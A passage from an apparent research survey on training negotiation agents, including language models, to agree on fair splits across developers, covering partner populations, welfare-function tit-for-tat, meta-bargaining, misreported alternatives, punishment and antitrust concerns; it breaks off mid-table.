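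The old partners have to stay in the population for this to work. If each new generation replaced the last, a population that always demanded 3 would produce agents that demanded 7, and those would produce agents that demanded 3 again. Agents for both roles also have to come from the same pool. If player 1's agents mostly demand 7 and player 2's mostly demand 3, each side's best response to the other preserves the lopsided split.

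### Agreeable partners produce greedy agents

The third mix resembles a mistake in early work on negotiation in natural language. The standard method was to train a neural network to imitate human conversations, then use reinforcement learning to improve one copy against a frozen one. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that about 80 per cent of the human conversations in the Deal or No Deal dataset ended in agreement. The frozen copy therefore accepted almost anything, and its opponent learned to take nearly everything.

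The researchers trained six agents to see what would fix this problem. Three were rewarded only for their own points, and the other three also had a Fehr–Schmidt penalty with α and β both set to 0.75. Within each group, one agent trained against the imitation model, one against an already trained selfish agent and one against an already trained fair agent. Both sides scored zero if they reached 20 messages without a deal. Each agent then negotiated with nearly 100 people, who could win a bonus that depended partly on their own results.

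| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| **Selfish** | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| **Selfish** | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| **Fair** | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| **Fair** | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| **Fair** | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

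Changing the training partner mattered only for the selfish agents. The one trained with an uncompromising partner had reached deadlock often enough to learn to avoid it, and it failed to reach a deal about half as often as the one trained with the imitation model. The people it negotiated with also did better, although the two agents' own scores did not differ significantly.

The difference was much larger when agents bargained with each other. The selfish agent trained with the imitation model scored 8.67 points against a fair agent but only 1.07 against a copy of itself. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner scored 5.88 against a copy of itself and at least 5.49 against every other agent in the study.

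Each of these agents had only one training partner, so the study is about choosing a partner well, not variety. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent on several personalities, but the training became unstable. They suspected that the conversations were too short for the agent to tell its partners apart.

### Growing a population with the Nash product

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, or PSRO, systematically adds trained agents to the pool. It begins with one simple policy for each player and simulates games to estimate how all the policies do against each other. A formula then assigns a weight to each policy, and each player trains a best response to the other side's weighted mixture. These new policies join the pool for the next cycle.

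A developer can introduce a fairness rule through the formula for the weights. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes choosing the weights that maximise the Nash product of the players' expected gains. A computer can find these weights by gradually adjusting them to increase the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which peaks at the same point as the product and has no other peaks where the search could get stuck.

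In the demand game, more than one outcome maximizes the Nash product. If each side's pool contains one policy for each demand, the largest possible product is 25. The players can reach it by both demanding 5 or by tossing a coin between 7–3 and 3–7, since each then expects 5. An agent trained against a partner that demands 3 and 7 equally often would, as before, learn to demand 7. The proposed algorithm avoids this because it starts from equal weights and, by symmetry, ends up with equal weight on the three exact splits. The partner then makes each demand a third of the time, so the best response is to demand 5.

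The researchers tested these weights in simulations of Colored Trails, a game in which two players propose trades of coloured chips to a third, and all three use their chips to move towards a flag. Rules based on the Nash product were five of the six that came closest to outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse.

They also ran an experiment with 346 people, who played Deal or No Deal for real money and exchanged only proposals. Some played each other, and another 129 played five agents chosen from more than a hundred: the two most competitive, the most cooperative, the fairest, and an independent learner trained by self-play without a population.

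| Agent | Person's average | Agent's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairest** | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
| **Most cooperative** | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
| **Independent learner** | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| **Competitive 2** | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| **Competitive 1** | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93, and only the fairest agent achieved a comparable joint result with people. However, its principal would have received about 1.4 points less than the person it bargained with. The researchers had picked this agent because the gaps between the two sides' scores were small in its games with other agents, but its splits with people were less equal. The independent learner earned its principal the most, although its margin over the fairest agent is within the statistical uncertainty.

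The fairest and most cooperative of these agents used the Nash product in the look-ahead search that chose their moves, but none of the agents had trained on mixtures weighted by it. The fairest agent and both competitive agents used weights from another rule, and the most cooperative agent used equal weights. The fairest agent and the second competitive one shared a weighting rule, but the competitive one searched for moves that raised its own payoff. The search objective may therefore explain more of the result than the population does.

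### Fixed partners for language models

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give three reasons for training a language model against a single fixed opponent. Rewards are easier to interpret when the opponent doesn't change. Two models that learn together can drift into degenerate play. And a model can learn more from a strong opponent than from a weak one. The team trained two sizes of Qwen3 against GPT-4.1 and then tested them against o3-mini, an opponent not used in training.

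The smaller model, playing the buyer, first learned to imitate another model's negotiations. This raised its share of the gain in completed deals from 22 to 41 per cent against GPT-4.1, and from 11 to 36 per cent against o3-mini, but it closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but its shares fell back to 20 and 12 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward, which was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a losing deal. Even so, they recommend more diverse opponents for future training.

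In their results, the trained buyer did worse against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1, but so did the untrained one, because o3-mini bargains harder. A drop in performance with a held-out partner is therefore evidence of overfitting only if it is larger than the untrained model's drop.

The same caution applies to the buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which trained against one fixed seller. Its deal rate fell from 92 per cent with that kind of seller to 75 per cent with a stronger one it had not trained against, and its average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. But the untrained model's deal rate also fell, from 73 to 61 per cent, so most of the lost deals may be due to the seller's greater strength.

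### Training both sides at once

In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of overfitting. They compared training against a frozen partner with Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning, in which two separate models learn together. Each model has its own reward and learns only from its own words. In 70 per cent of training rounds the current versions play each other, and in the rest one of them plays an older copy of its partner. The two models also update at different rates.

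The table gives the percentage of Deal or No Deal negotiations in which models with 9 billion parameters reached an agreement. None of these models had trained with GLM-5.2.

| Training | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against frozen Qwen-3.5-9B** | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| **Against DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
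| **Both sides, agent 0** | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| **Both sides, agent 1** | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |

The agents trained together did best with unfamiliar partners, and they did not make large concessions to reach agreement. In deals with GLM-5.2, agent 0 kept 59 per cent of the value it placed on the whole pool of items, and agent 1 kept 67 per cent. The agent trained against DeepSeek V4 Pro also kept 59 per cent.

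The two agents had still adapted to each other, and agreement fell by about 26 percentage points when either negotiated with a copy of itself. In their deals with each other, agent 1 kept 81 per cent of the value it placed on the pool, while agent 0 kept only 56 per cent. Training both sides improved compatibility, but the method does nothing to encourage an equal split.

Wang and colleagues also tried a varied but frozen population, in a task where an agent phones a simulated customer about buying a car and asks for permission to follow up by message. An agent trained with three different frontier models as customers succeeded at least once in three calls with 64.2 per cent of held-out customers. Agents trained with just one model as the customer reached 78.8 and 84.6 per cent, and the agent trained alongside a learning customer reached 89.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that training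 with two of the three customers interfered with what the agent had learned from the third. This is one comparison in one sales task, but it suggests that adding variety does not always help.

Giving both sides a shared reward did even worse, at 38 per cent. The two models developed habits that raised the shared score without persuading the customer.

### Choosing partners that differ enough

Varied training partners help only if they differ in the ways that an agent's later partners will, and the same applies to test partners. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller with one version of a buyer and tested it with a pool of three, taken from iterations 50, 60 and 70 of the same training run. Buyers this closely related probably share most of their conventions, so success with all three is weak evidence that the seller would be compatible with another company's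 buyer.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* gives a subtler example. Its sellers trained with two GPT models as buyers and then faced two new buyers, a later GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with ten times the standard learning rate, improved on average, but an average over both buyers doesn't show that it scored 0.175 higher with the new GPT buyer than with Claude. For the other sellers of that size, the difference was at most 0.079.

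The partner missing from training may also be a competitor. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a negotiator trained only in one-to-one talks made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Training the same design against rivals prevented that collapse, but the resulting negotiator failed because some of its inputs had different values in deployment than in training.

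### How to produce variety, and a danger in bargaining

Research on cooperative games has developed several ways to make a population of partners more varied, and Teiletche and colleagues compare four of them with their own. The simplest trains partners with different random seeds. Fictitious Co-Play, the FCP method in Li and Wellman's comparison, also includes earlier checkpoints of those partners. A third method rewards the population for varied actions, and a fourth, CoMeDi, searches for partners that score badly with those already in the population.

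Partners can move differently and still have the same strategy. In a cooking game, the partners produced by different seeds and checkpoints nearly all fetched onions, so the agents trained with them never learned to fetch onions themselves. In PopGen, a new method, a language model describes many styles of play in words and keeps the best descriptions. PopGen then turns each one into a short program, and a vision model checks whether the program's play matches the description. If it doesn't, another model suggests corrections.

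Agents trained on these programs had the highest average score in all four games when paired with scripted partners they had not trained with. With the least compatible of those partners, their average in the cooking game was 31, compared with 11 for the next best method, though results varied widely between runs. Agents trained with only one or two distinct partners all failed completely with at least one held-out partner. Training with three improved the worst results sharply, and using more than four raised the average only slightly.

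A developer could use the same approach to write bargaining partners, such as one that insists on equality, one that takes turns, and one that starts with a high demand and concedes slowly. But Teiletche and colleagues tested only games with a shared reward, and two of the techniques they describe could do harm in bargaining.

The first is to give an agent more practice with the partners it does worst with, which in the demand game are those that demand 7. Suppose 20 per cent of partners demand 3, 60 per cent demand 5 and 20 per cent demand 7, and the agent has learned to demand 5. If training triples the frequency of the partners that demand 7, they make up 43 per cent of its games, and the agent switches to demanding 3. Learning to work with a difficult partner has no downside in a cooperative game, but in the demand game it means learning to accept a bad deal.

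CoMeDi's search raises a similar problem because it would favour adding a partner that demands 7 to a population that demands 5, since that partner would score as badly as possible with the population. A developer who wants varied partners without teaching the agent to give in to high demands can keep the share of partners that demand 7 below 40 per cent. The developer should also measure both the finished agent's average payoff and its performance on the exploitability tests.

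### Agents that identify their partner

In a repeated game, an agent can do better than any fixed demand if it sees the partner's first demand and the partner never changes its demand. From the second round on, the agent can demand 7 from partners that ask for 3, 5 from those that ask for 5, and 3 from those that ask for 7. In the population with shares of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, it averages 4.4 a round instead of 3. With shares of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, it averages 5 instead of 4.

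Real partners are less predictable, so the agent has to estimate probabilities. The agents in the experiment with 346 people used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy in their population after every proposal. In the demand game, suppose each partner makes its usual demand 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two demands 10 per cent of the time. With the first mix, an agent that sees a demand of 7 should raise the probability that its partner usually demands 7 from 50 to 89 per cent, and concede. If it sees a demand of 5 instead, the probability that its partner usually demands 5 rises from 30 to 77 per cent, and its best next demand is 5.

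*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) tested an agent that starts with no knowledge of its partner. It plays 60 rounds with a pie of 10 and may demand any whole number from 1 to 9. It counts how the partner responds to each pair of demands and uses the counts to plan ten rounds ahead. Its reward combines its own payoff with a penalty for any difference between the sum of the two demands and 10. The rule-based partner in the table asks for more when part of the pie went unclaimed. When the demands total more than 10, it lowers its next demand if it had asked for more than half.

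| Players | Rounds with compatible demands | Total payoff, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner that doesn't learn, with rule-based partner** | 51.5% | 272 |
| **Learning planner, with rule-based partner** | 66.4% | 365 |
| **Two planners that don't learn** | 76.6% | 438 |
| **Two learning planners** | 92.2% | 535 |

These are averages over different penalty weights. Learning about the partner improved compatibility in both settings, most clearly when both players did it. The two learners had identical average payoffs, but this doesn't show that individual games ended fairly, because the experiment treats the learners symmetrically.

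An agent that adjusts to its partner's demands rewards the partner for demanding more. Whether it also learns to resist depends on its training partners. Suppose a partner has demanded 7 out of 10 and nine rounds remain. If the agent concedes in every round, it earns 27. If it instead demands 5 once, it gets nothing in that round. It then earns 40 in total if the partner drops to 5 for good, or 24 if the partner never moves and the agent concedes from then on. Resisting therefore earns more on average if more than 19 per cent of the partners that open with 7 will back down. If every training partner makes a fixed demand, none will back down, and the agent learns that resisting is always a mistake.

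### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports that this vulnerability can lead to a good outcome. In the study's 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learner and half with a simple program drawn at random. Each program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

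Agents trained in this mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other. Agents trained only with another learner defected, and so did agents that were told at the start who their partner was. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to identify their partner themselves.

First, by training against the random programs, an agent learned to recognise its partner within an episode and switch to the best reply without changing its parameters. Second, this ability to adapt made the agent vulnerable to *extortion*, in which a partner makes cooperation the agent's best reply but keeps the larger share of the benefit. The frozen adaptive agent in the earlier exploitability test was extorted in this way. Third, when the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in what they learned from those episodes.

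The first two steps should also apply to dividing a pie, where a stubborn partner can already exploit an agent that accepts whatever is left.

The third step may not carry over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each extorting agent presses the other to cooperate, and both benefit if both cooperate. In the demand game, each presses the other to accept a smaller share, so they cannot both succeed. If one gives way first, they split 7 and 3, and which agent gets the 7 may vary from run to run. If both adapt equally fast, they may not settle. For example, if both start by demanding 7 and then each demands what the other's last demand would have left, they will alternate between both demanding 7, which ends in breakdown, and both demanding 3, like the mismatched turn-takers.

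Equal division could still emerge, because two agents that both refuse anything below 5 lose nothing by agreeing on 5. But the study tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it gives no evidence that mutual pressure would lead to equal division. Agreement would be harder still in the asymmetric concert game, because each agent could press for the outcome that is fair by its own rule, and a varied population gives the two no reason to prefer the same rule.

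## Agreeing on one bargaining solution before training

If neither training with varied partners nor other-play leads two developers to the same fairness rule, they can agree on a single welfare function before training. Each developer then trains its agent towards the outcome that scores highest on that function.

The proposal comes from researchers connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on conflict between AI systems. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) sketched a scheme in which two parties choose a welfare function to maximise jointly and punish departures from it. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) added that the principals should also agree on a class of learning algorithms, because agents may keep learning after deployment. Stastny and colleagues put coordination by the principals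 first among their suggested remedies for clashes.

### What the agreement has to settle

Developers who choose the same rule can still train agents that make incompatible demands, so they need to agree on more than which rule to use. The table gives one possible set of terms for the demand game, with an example of what can go wrong without each term.

| Item | Possible term | What can happen without it |
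|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Nash | One agent plays for the largest total and the other for equality |
| **Disagreement point** | 0 for each player | One developer assumes an outside offer worth 2, and its agent holds out for an average of 6 |
| **Payoff scale** | One unit of pie counts as 1 for both | Under the egalitarian rule, player 1 expects 5 units and player 2 expects 6⅔ |
| **Feasible deals** | 3–7, 5–5 and 7–3 | One agent expects a contract term that the other cannot offer |
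| **Ties** | 5–5 in every round | One agent demands 5 each time while the other takes turns at 7 and 3 |
| **Violations** | Keep demanding 5 | One agent gives way to a demand of 7, and its partner learns to repeat it |

Some rules require developers to agree on fewer terms than others. The egalitarian rule needs both a common scale and a disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't need a common scale, but the developers must agree on the most extreme deals available. The Nash rule needs neither the scale nor the extreme deals, so it is probably the easiest to write down, though it is harder to train for than a plain sum.

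Even when the rule picks a single pair of payoffs, there may be ties to break between different ways of reaching it. In the asymmetric concert game, the Nash rule picks (3, 1.5), which the players can reach by tossing a shared coin or by alternating. Two agents that alternate but start at different concerts never meet. Agreeing on a term such as "Bach on odd-numbered evenings" would prevent this.

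Stastny and colleagues define a *norm* as a set of compliant policies, a test for departures from them, and a punishment to use when the test detects one. Developers who agree only on the compliant policies have left out the test and the punishment.

### Tit-for-tat built around a welfare function

In their November 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues used an algorithm called amTFT(w), where w is the welfare function, to train agents that follow a chosen rule. It generalises *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed in 2017 for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex game, an agent first has to learn what cooperating and retaliating involve.

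1. The agent learns a pair of cooperative policies, one for each player, that together maximise w.
2. It learns a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as small as possible.
3. During play, it compares the reward from the partner's actual action with the reward from the cooperative action, and treats the difference as a debit against the partner.
4. When it detects a defection in this way, it switches to the punishment policy. It simulates 20 steps of play to decide how long to punish.

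The original algorithm maximised only the sum of the payoffs and punished by playing selfishly. Both versions need the partner's rewards during both training and play.

The March 2021 draft tests amTFT on the repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The two welfare functions are the sum of the payoffs and the same sum minus a penalty for inequality. The averages below come from 40 training runs, with episodes of 100 rounds.

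| Rules | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use the sum** | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| **Both penalise inequality** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| **One of each** | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

When agents from separate runs shared a rule, they did almost as well as agents that had trained together. The payoffs of 3.87 and 0.97 imply that the players met in about 97 per cent of rounds, compared with 45 per cent for the LOLA agents in the same game. Agents with different rules never met, regardless of which player followed which rule.

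The tit-for-tat part of the algorithm did not help the mismatched pairs. A player that goes to the wrong concert gains nothing by it, so its partner records no defection and carries on as before. Even if the partner had noticed, it would have had no other cooperative policy to switch to.

The November paper adds a harder game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits from it more. Each Disagreement coin belongs to one agent, which collects it alone. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total. Under a rule that favours equality, the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes a Disagreement coin. The table shows normalised scores in cross-play, where 1 is the best outcome under at least one of the two rules.

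| | Second agent uses the sum | Second agent penalises inequality |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First agent penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

One mismatch was harmless, probably because each agent followed the rule that favoured its partner, so neither had anything to punish. In the other, disastrous mismatch, an agent trained on the sum would treat its partner's occasional Disagreement coin as a defection, and the paper confirms that amTFT agents did punish some actions that served an impartial rule. An agreement is therefore most valuable, and also hardest to get, when each developer would otherwise pick the rule that suits its own side.

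These results make the method look slightly better than it is. In the concert game, some runs trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them without reporting how many there were. If one run in ten missed its target in this way, and two developers each deployed a single unchecked run, their agents would clash in 18 per cent of pairings. But the failure is easy to see in self-play, where the payoffs are (2, 2) instead of (4, 1), so the agreement could require each developer to run this check and retrain if necessary.

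The researchers chose both welfare functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them step by step. The experiments therefore don't show how reliably separate developers could train towards the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### Bargaining over the rule

If the developers want different rules, they face another bargaining problem before training begins. In the concert game, player 1's developer prefers the utilitarian rule, which gives its agent 4, to the Nash rule (3) and the egalitarian rule (2). Player 2's developer ranks them in the opposite order.

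Developers have some advantages over their agents here. They can talk for months, and they are choosing a rule for many future games, so they may not know which side it will favour. A company whose agents play both parts equally often would average 2.5 per game under the utilitarian rule, 2.25 under the Nash rule and 2 under the egalitarian rule. Two such companies would both choose the utilitarian rule if they treated payoffs in the two roles as comparable. A company that only represents buyers would have no such reason to compromise.

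Economists call the choice between solutions *meta-bargaining*. In the basic setup, each player proposes a bargaining solution, and a fixed procedure turns the two proposals into an outcome. The founding paper is *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), whose title is its conclusion.

A simple procedure illustrates why the Nash rule might win. If the proposals conflict, the players delete every outcome that gives either player more than that player's own proposed rule would, then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes. In the concert game where the hall limits the pair to Bach on half of their evenings, player 1 proposes the Nash rule, which picks (3, 1.5), and player 2 proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which picks about (2.57, 1.71).

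After the first deletion, player 2 can get at most 1.71 instead of 2. This lower maximum changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice to (2.8, 1.6), then to about (2.90, 1.55), and so on towards (3, 1.5). The Nash choice never changes, because it remains available and the Nash rule is independent of irrelevant alternatives. This property, which Nash defended as an axiom, therefore becomes an advantage in bargaining.

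Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, extended the result to any number of players and allowed every bargaining solution as a proposal. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, found that van Damme's procedure can fail to produce a Pareto-optimal outcome, and fixed this without changing the conclusion.

But other procedures favour other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) discusses a modification by Chun under which only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium choice in every game. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) presents a procedure that leads to the Nash solution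 if players can't revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely.

Another option is to compromise between the proposals. *A Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Peris, Subiza and Marco, 1995) presents a procedure for doing this and gives axioms that characterise it. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) presents one that improves the disagreement point in stages until the players reach the Pareto frontier.

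This sort of compromise can still favour an inflexible rule. Suppose that at each stage, the players raise the disagreement point to the payoffs that both proposals guarantee. In the asymmetric concert game, the utilitarian proposal of (4, 1) and the egalitarian proposal of (2, 2) both guarantee (2, 1). Equal gains from there lead to about (2.67, 1.67), but the utilitarian proposal stays at (4, 1) because it does not depend on the disagreement point. Both proposals now guarantee (2.67, 1), so the egalitarian proposal moves to (3.11, 1.44), and the process ends at (4, 1), with player 2 making all the concessions.

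Developers therefore can't use the theory to avoid arguing about which rule to adopt, because people who disagree about the rule have as much reason to disagree about the procedure. The theory may still help if one procedure is already customary, or if neither side can predict whom a procedure will favour.

### Claiming a better alternative than one has

Once the developers have a rule, each can gain by feeding it false information. If the players can divide a pie of 10 in any proportion, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, the Nash rule gives player 1

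(10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If neither side has an alternative, each gets 5. If player 1's developer claims that its principal could get 2 elsewhere, the split becomes 6 and 4. With demands limited to 3, 5 and 7, the agents could average this split by alternating between 5–5 and 7–3. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same answer here.

If both developers claim 2, the split returns to 5 and 5, so each has a reason to claim more. Against a claim of d₂, player 1's best claim is 10 − d₂, which it receives in full. If it claims more, the two claims total more than 10 and no deal is acceptable under the rule. This is the Nash demand game, with the claimed disagreement payoffs acting as the demands.

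A cleverer rule can't fully solve this. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies players who know what every agreement is worth to both of them, but not what the other would get without one. Both know that some agreement is better than none. The result below applies when the best agreements lie on a straight line, as they do when the players divide a pie or can pay each other money, and every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. Under these conditions, a rule that always produces an efficient agreement can't give a player more for having a better alternative, because a player with a poor alternative would then claim to have a good one.

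The only way to reward a good alternative is to let some talks fail. Suppose player 2 has no alternative, and player 1 has one worth either 0 or 2. The rule gives player 1 a share of 5 if it claims 0 and 6 if it claims 2. To stop a player with nothing from claiming 2, talks must fail at least one time in six after that claim, which lowers its average payoff to 6 × 5/6 = 5, the same as it would get by claiming 0. At that rate, a player whose alternative really is worth 2 averages 5.33, because it gets the 2 when talks fail. It therefore gains only 0.33 over claiming 0, instead of the full 1 it would gain if talks never failed.

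Equal division of the gains works especially badly when the players do not both know the disagreement payoffs. Van Damme and Lang prove that if these payoffs are statistically independent, any rule that gives both players the same expected gain, whatever their disagreement payoffs, ends in disagreement unless both players have the lowest disagreement payoffs possible. When both players know the disagreement payoffs, an efficient and equal division always exists.

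Developers could avoid the problem by specifying the disagreement point in the agreement and ignoring unsupported claims. Van Damme and Lang show that in a symmetric game of this kind, an even split of the expected payoffs is the only outcome that is both impartial and efficient. But a principal with a real alternative worth 6 will refuse a share of 5. The agreement could allow for this by accepting alternatives that a party can prove, such as a signed offer from someone else.

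### Agreements for complicated negotiations

In the demand game, the developers only have to agree on a demand of 5. But a contract with ten terms and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions, too many for the developers to discuss one by one. If the value of each term doesn't depend on the others, 30 numbers per side are enough to calculate every payoff. But the terms of real contracts often interact, and a principal may not want to reveal its numbers to the other side.

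Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination will probably be intractable as systems become more complex. They call for "low-bandwidth" methods, which would capture most of the benefit of an agreement with little communication. But their own experiments assume that each agent knows the other's rewards and has a correct model of the game. Real developers may train in different simulators and have reasons to hide their principals' preferences.

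Small differences in these inputs can cause bargaining to break down even when both developers follow the same rule in good faith. Suppose two agents are splitting a pie of 10, and each demands its calculated fair share, which is 5 plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their demands will exceed the pie half the time. If each agent instead demands 0.6 less than it calculates, their demands exceed the pie in only about 4 or 5 per cent of games, but leave 1.2 units unclaimed on average. The developers could avoid much of this loss by also agreeing on how to handle demands that slightly exceed the pie, for example by shrinking both in proportion. That would give each agent a reason to demand more, so the correction should apply only to small excesses.

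### Keeping and checking the agreement

Equal division is an equilibrium, so if both agents agree to it, neither gains by being the only one to deviate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agent gets its highest payoff by defecting while its partner cooperates as agreed.

In the demand game, a developer who suspects that the other agent will settle for 3 after a few breakdowns has a reason to deploy an agent that demands 7, whatever the two developers signed. The agreement therefore depends mostly on its term on violations, which has to make the agents hold out for long enough that the tactic isn't worth trying. An agent that holds out gives up the 3 it could have accepted in each round.

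Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that punishment can deter defection, but an agent that keeps punishing may damage its own interests. Permanent punishment is also dangerous when agents make mistakes. If each of two agents has a 1 per cent chance per round of wrongly detecting a violation, the chance that neither does so in 100 rounds is only 13 per cent. Stastny and colleagues prove that permanent punishment can leave two agents stuck punishing each other if they follow different rules.

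Clifton and Riché built a more forgiving system called *learning tit-for-tat*, for agents that keep learning during play. Each agent learns one policy that maximises the sum of the payoffs and another that minimises the partner's payoff. It sees the partner's actions but not the partner's policy, so it has to infer whether the partner is also learning to maximise the sum. It does this by comparing how well two models explain the partner's recent actions, one that assumes a cooperative learner and one that allows for any behaviour. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode of 20 steps. It also announces the punishment so the partner doesn't mistake it for a new violation.

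Clifton and Riché also trained an exploiter that simulated the test and acted selfishly whenever it predicted that the test would miss the defection. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, learning tit-for-tat still reached the highest joint payoffs, both with a copy of itself and with the exploiter, which apparently learned to expect punishment. Neither game has competing ways to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test could distinguish a cheat from an honest partner who follows a different fairness rule.

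Some agreements are much easier to check than others. If both agents have to demand 5, a single demand of 7 is a clear violation. But if each has to insist on its favourite concert in a random half of rounds, it takes roughly 150 rounds to reliably detect a partner that insists 60 per cent of the time. A public coin removes this difficulty because everyone can see what each agent should have done.

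Developers could also check compliance before deployment by running each other's agents in agreed test games. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché) treats "perfect policy monitoring" as a separate case. Test games don't provide perfect monitoring, since an agent might behave differently after the test. Developers may also be unwilling to hand over working copies of their agents. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't reveal whether a principal had lied about its alternatives.

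### Whether rivals may agree

An agreement on how agents divide gains is also an agreement about prices. If a seller would accept anything above $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, an equal split of the gain means a price of $80. A buyer and a seller are free to agree on such a formula between themselves, but competing sellers who adopt it together run a legal risk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit price-fixing between competitors. The US Supreme Court made clear in its 1940 Socony-Vacuum decision that competitors can fix prices by agreeing on a formula as well as on a figure.

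The prohibition protects buyers. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a buyer with several competing sellers gets the whole gain from the trade. If the sellers' agents all insist on an equal split, the buyer gets only half, so a rule that looks fair between two parties can work as a cartel in a market.

Counting rival offers as part of the disagreement point would reduce this harm. If another seller's offer is worth 8 to the buyer, the Nash rule gives the buyer 9 and the seller 1. Fixing the disagreement point at zero to prevent false claims would take this benefit away from the buyer, which is another reason to count alternatives that a party can prove. An open standard that each company adopts independently would probably carry less legal risk than a private agreement between rivals, but publishing a pricing formula doesn't by itself make it lawful.

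### What existing protocols fix

The best-known protocols for commerce between agents deal with communication and payment. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, specifies how agents describe their abilities and exchange messages and tasks. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, covers how an agent completes a purchase from a merchant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, lets a user sign a record of what an agent may buy. An older standard, the Contract Net protocol from the standards body FIPA, sets the order in which agents call for proposals, submit them and accept or reject them.

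As originally published, none of these four specifies a split or names a bargaining solution. They could carry some of what an agreement needs, such as signed offers that prove an agent has an alternative or a message announcing which rule an agent follows, but the developers would still have to choose the rule.

Current language models do not behave as if their developers had already agreed on a bargaining solution. The models in Affonso's tests demanded widely different shares of the pie. If a model asks for less than half, a developer could gain by training an agent to demand the rest.

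## Accepting several fairness rules without being exploited

Developers who never agreed on a fairness rule can still avoid clashes between their agents if the agents accept more than one rule. An agent that prefers the largest total payoff can accept an equal split when its partner insists on one, so both get something. But a partner that expects this concession has no reason to accept any rule except its own favourite.

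### Agents that switch rules

Stastny and colleagues call a policy *norm-adaptive* if it can follow different norms depending on the game's history. They built one by extending amTFT, the tit-for-tat algorithm that follows a single welfare function. The new version, amTFT(W), has a set W of acceptable welfare functions and picks one to start with, either at random or by preference. If the partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent draws again from W. The agent punishes its partner only if the partner seems to be defecting.

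The order of these checks matters because amTFT with a single rule punished partners in the coin-collecting game for following a different impartial rule. The table shows normalised cross-play scores in that game for agents that accept as fairness rules the sum of the payoffs, a score that penalises inequality (the "equality rule" below), or both.

| | Second agent accepts the sum | Second agent accepts equality | Second agent accepts both |
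|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
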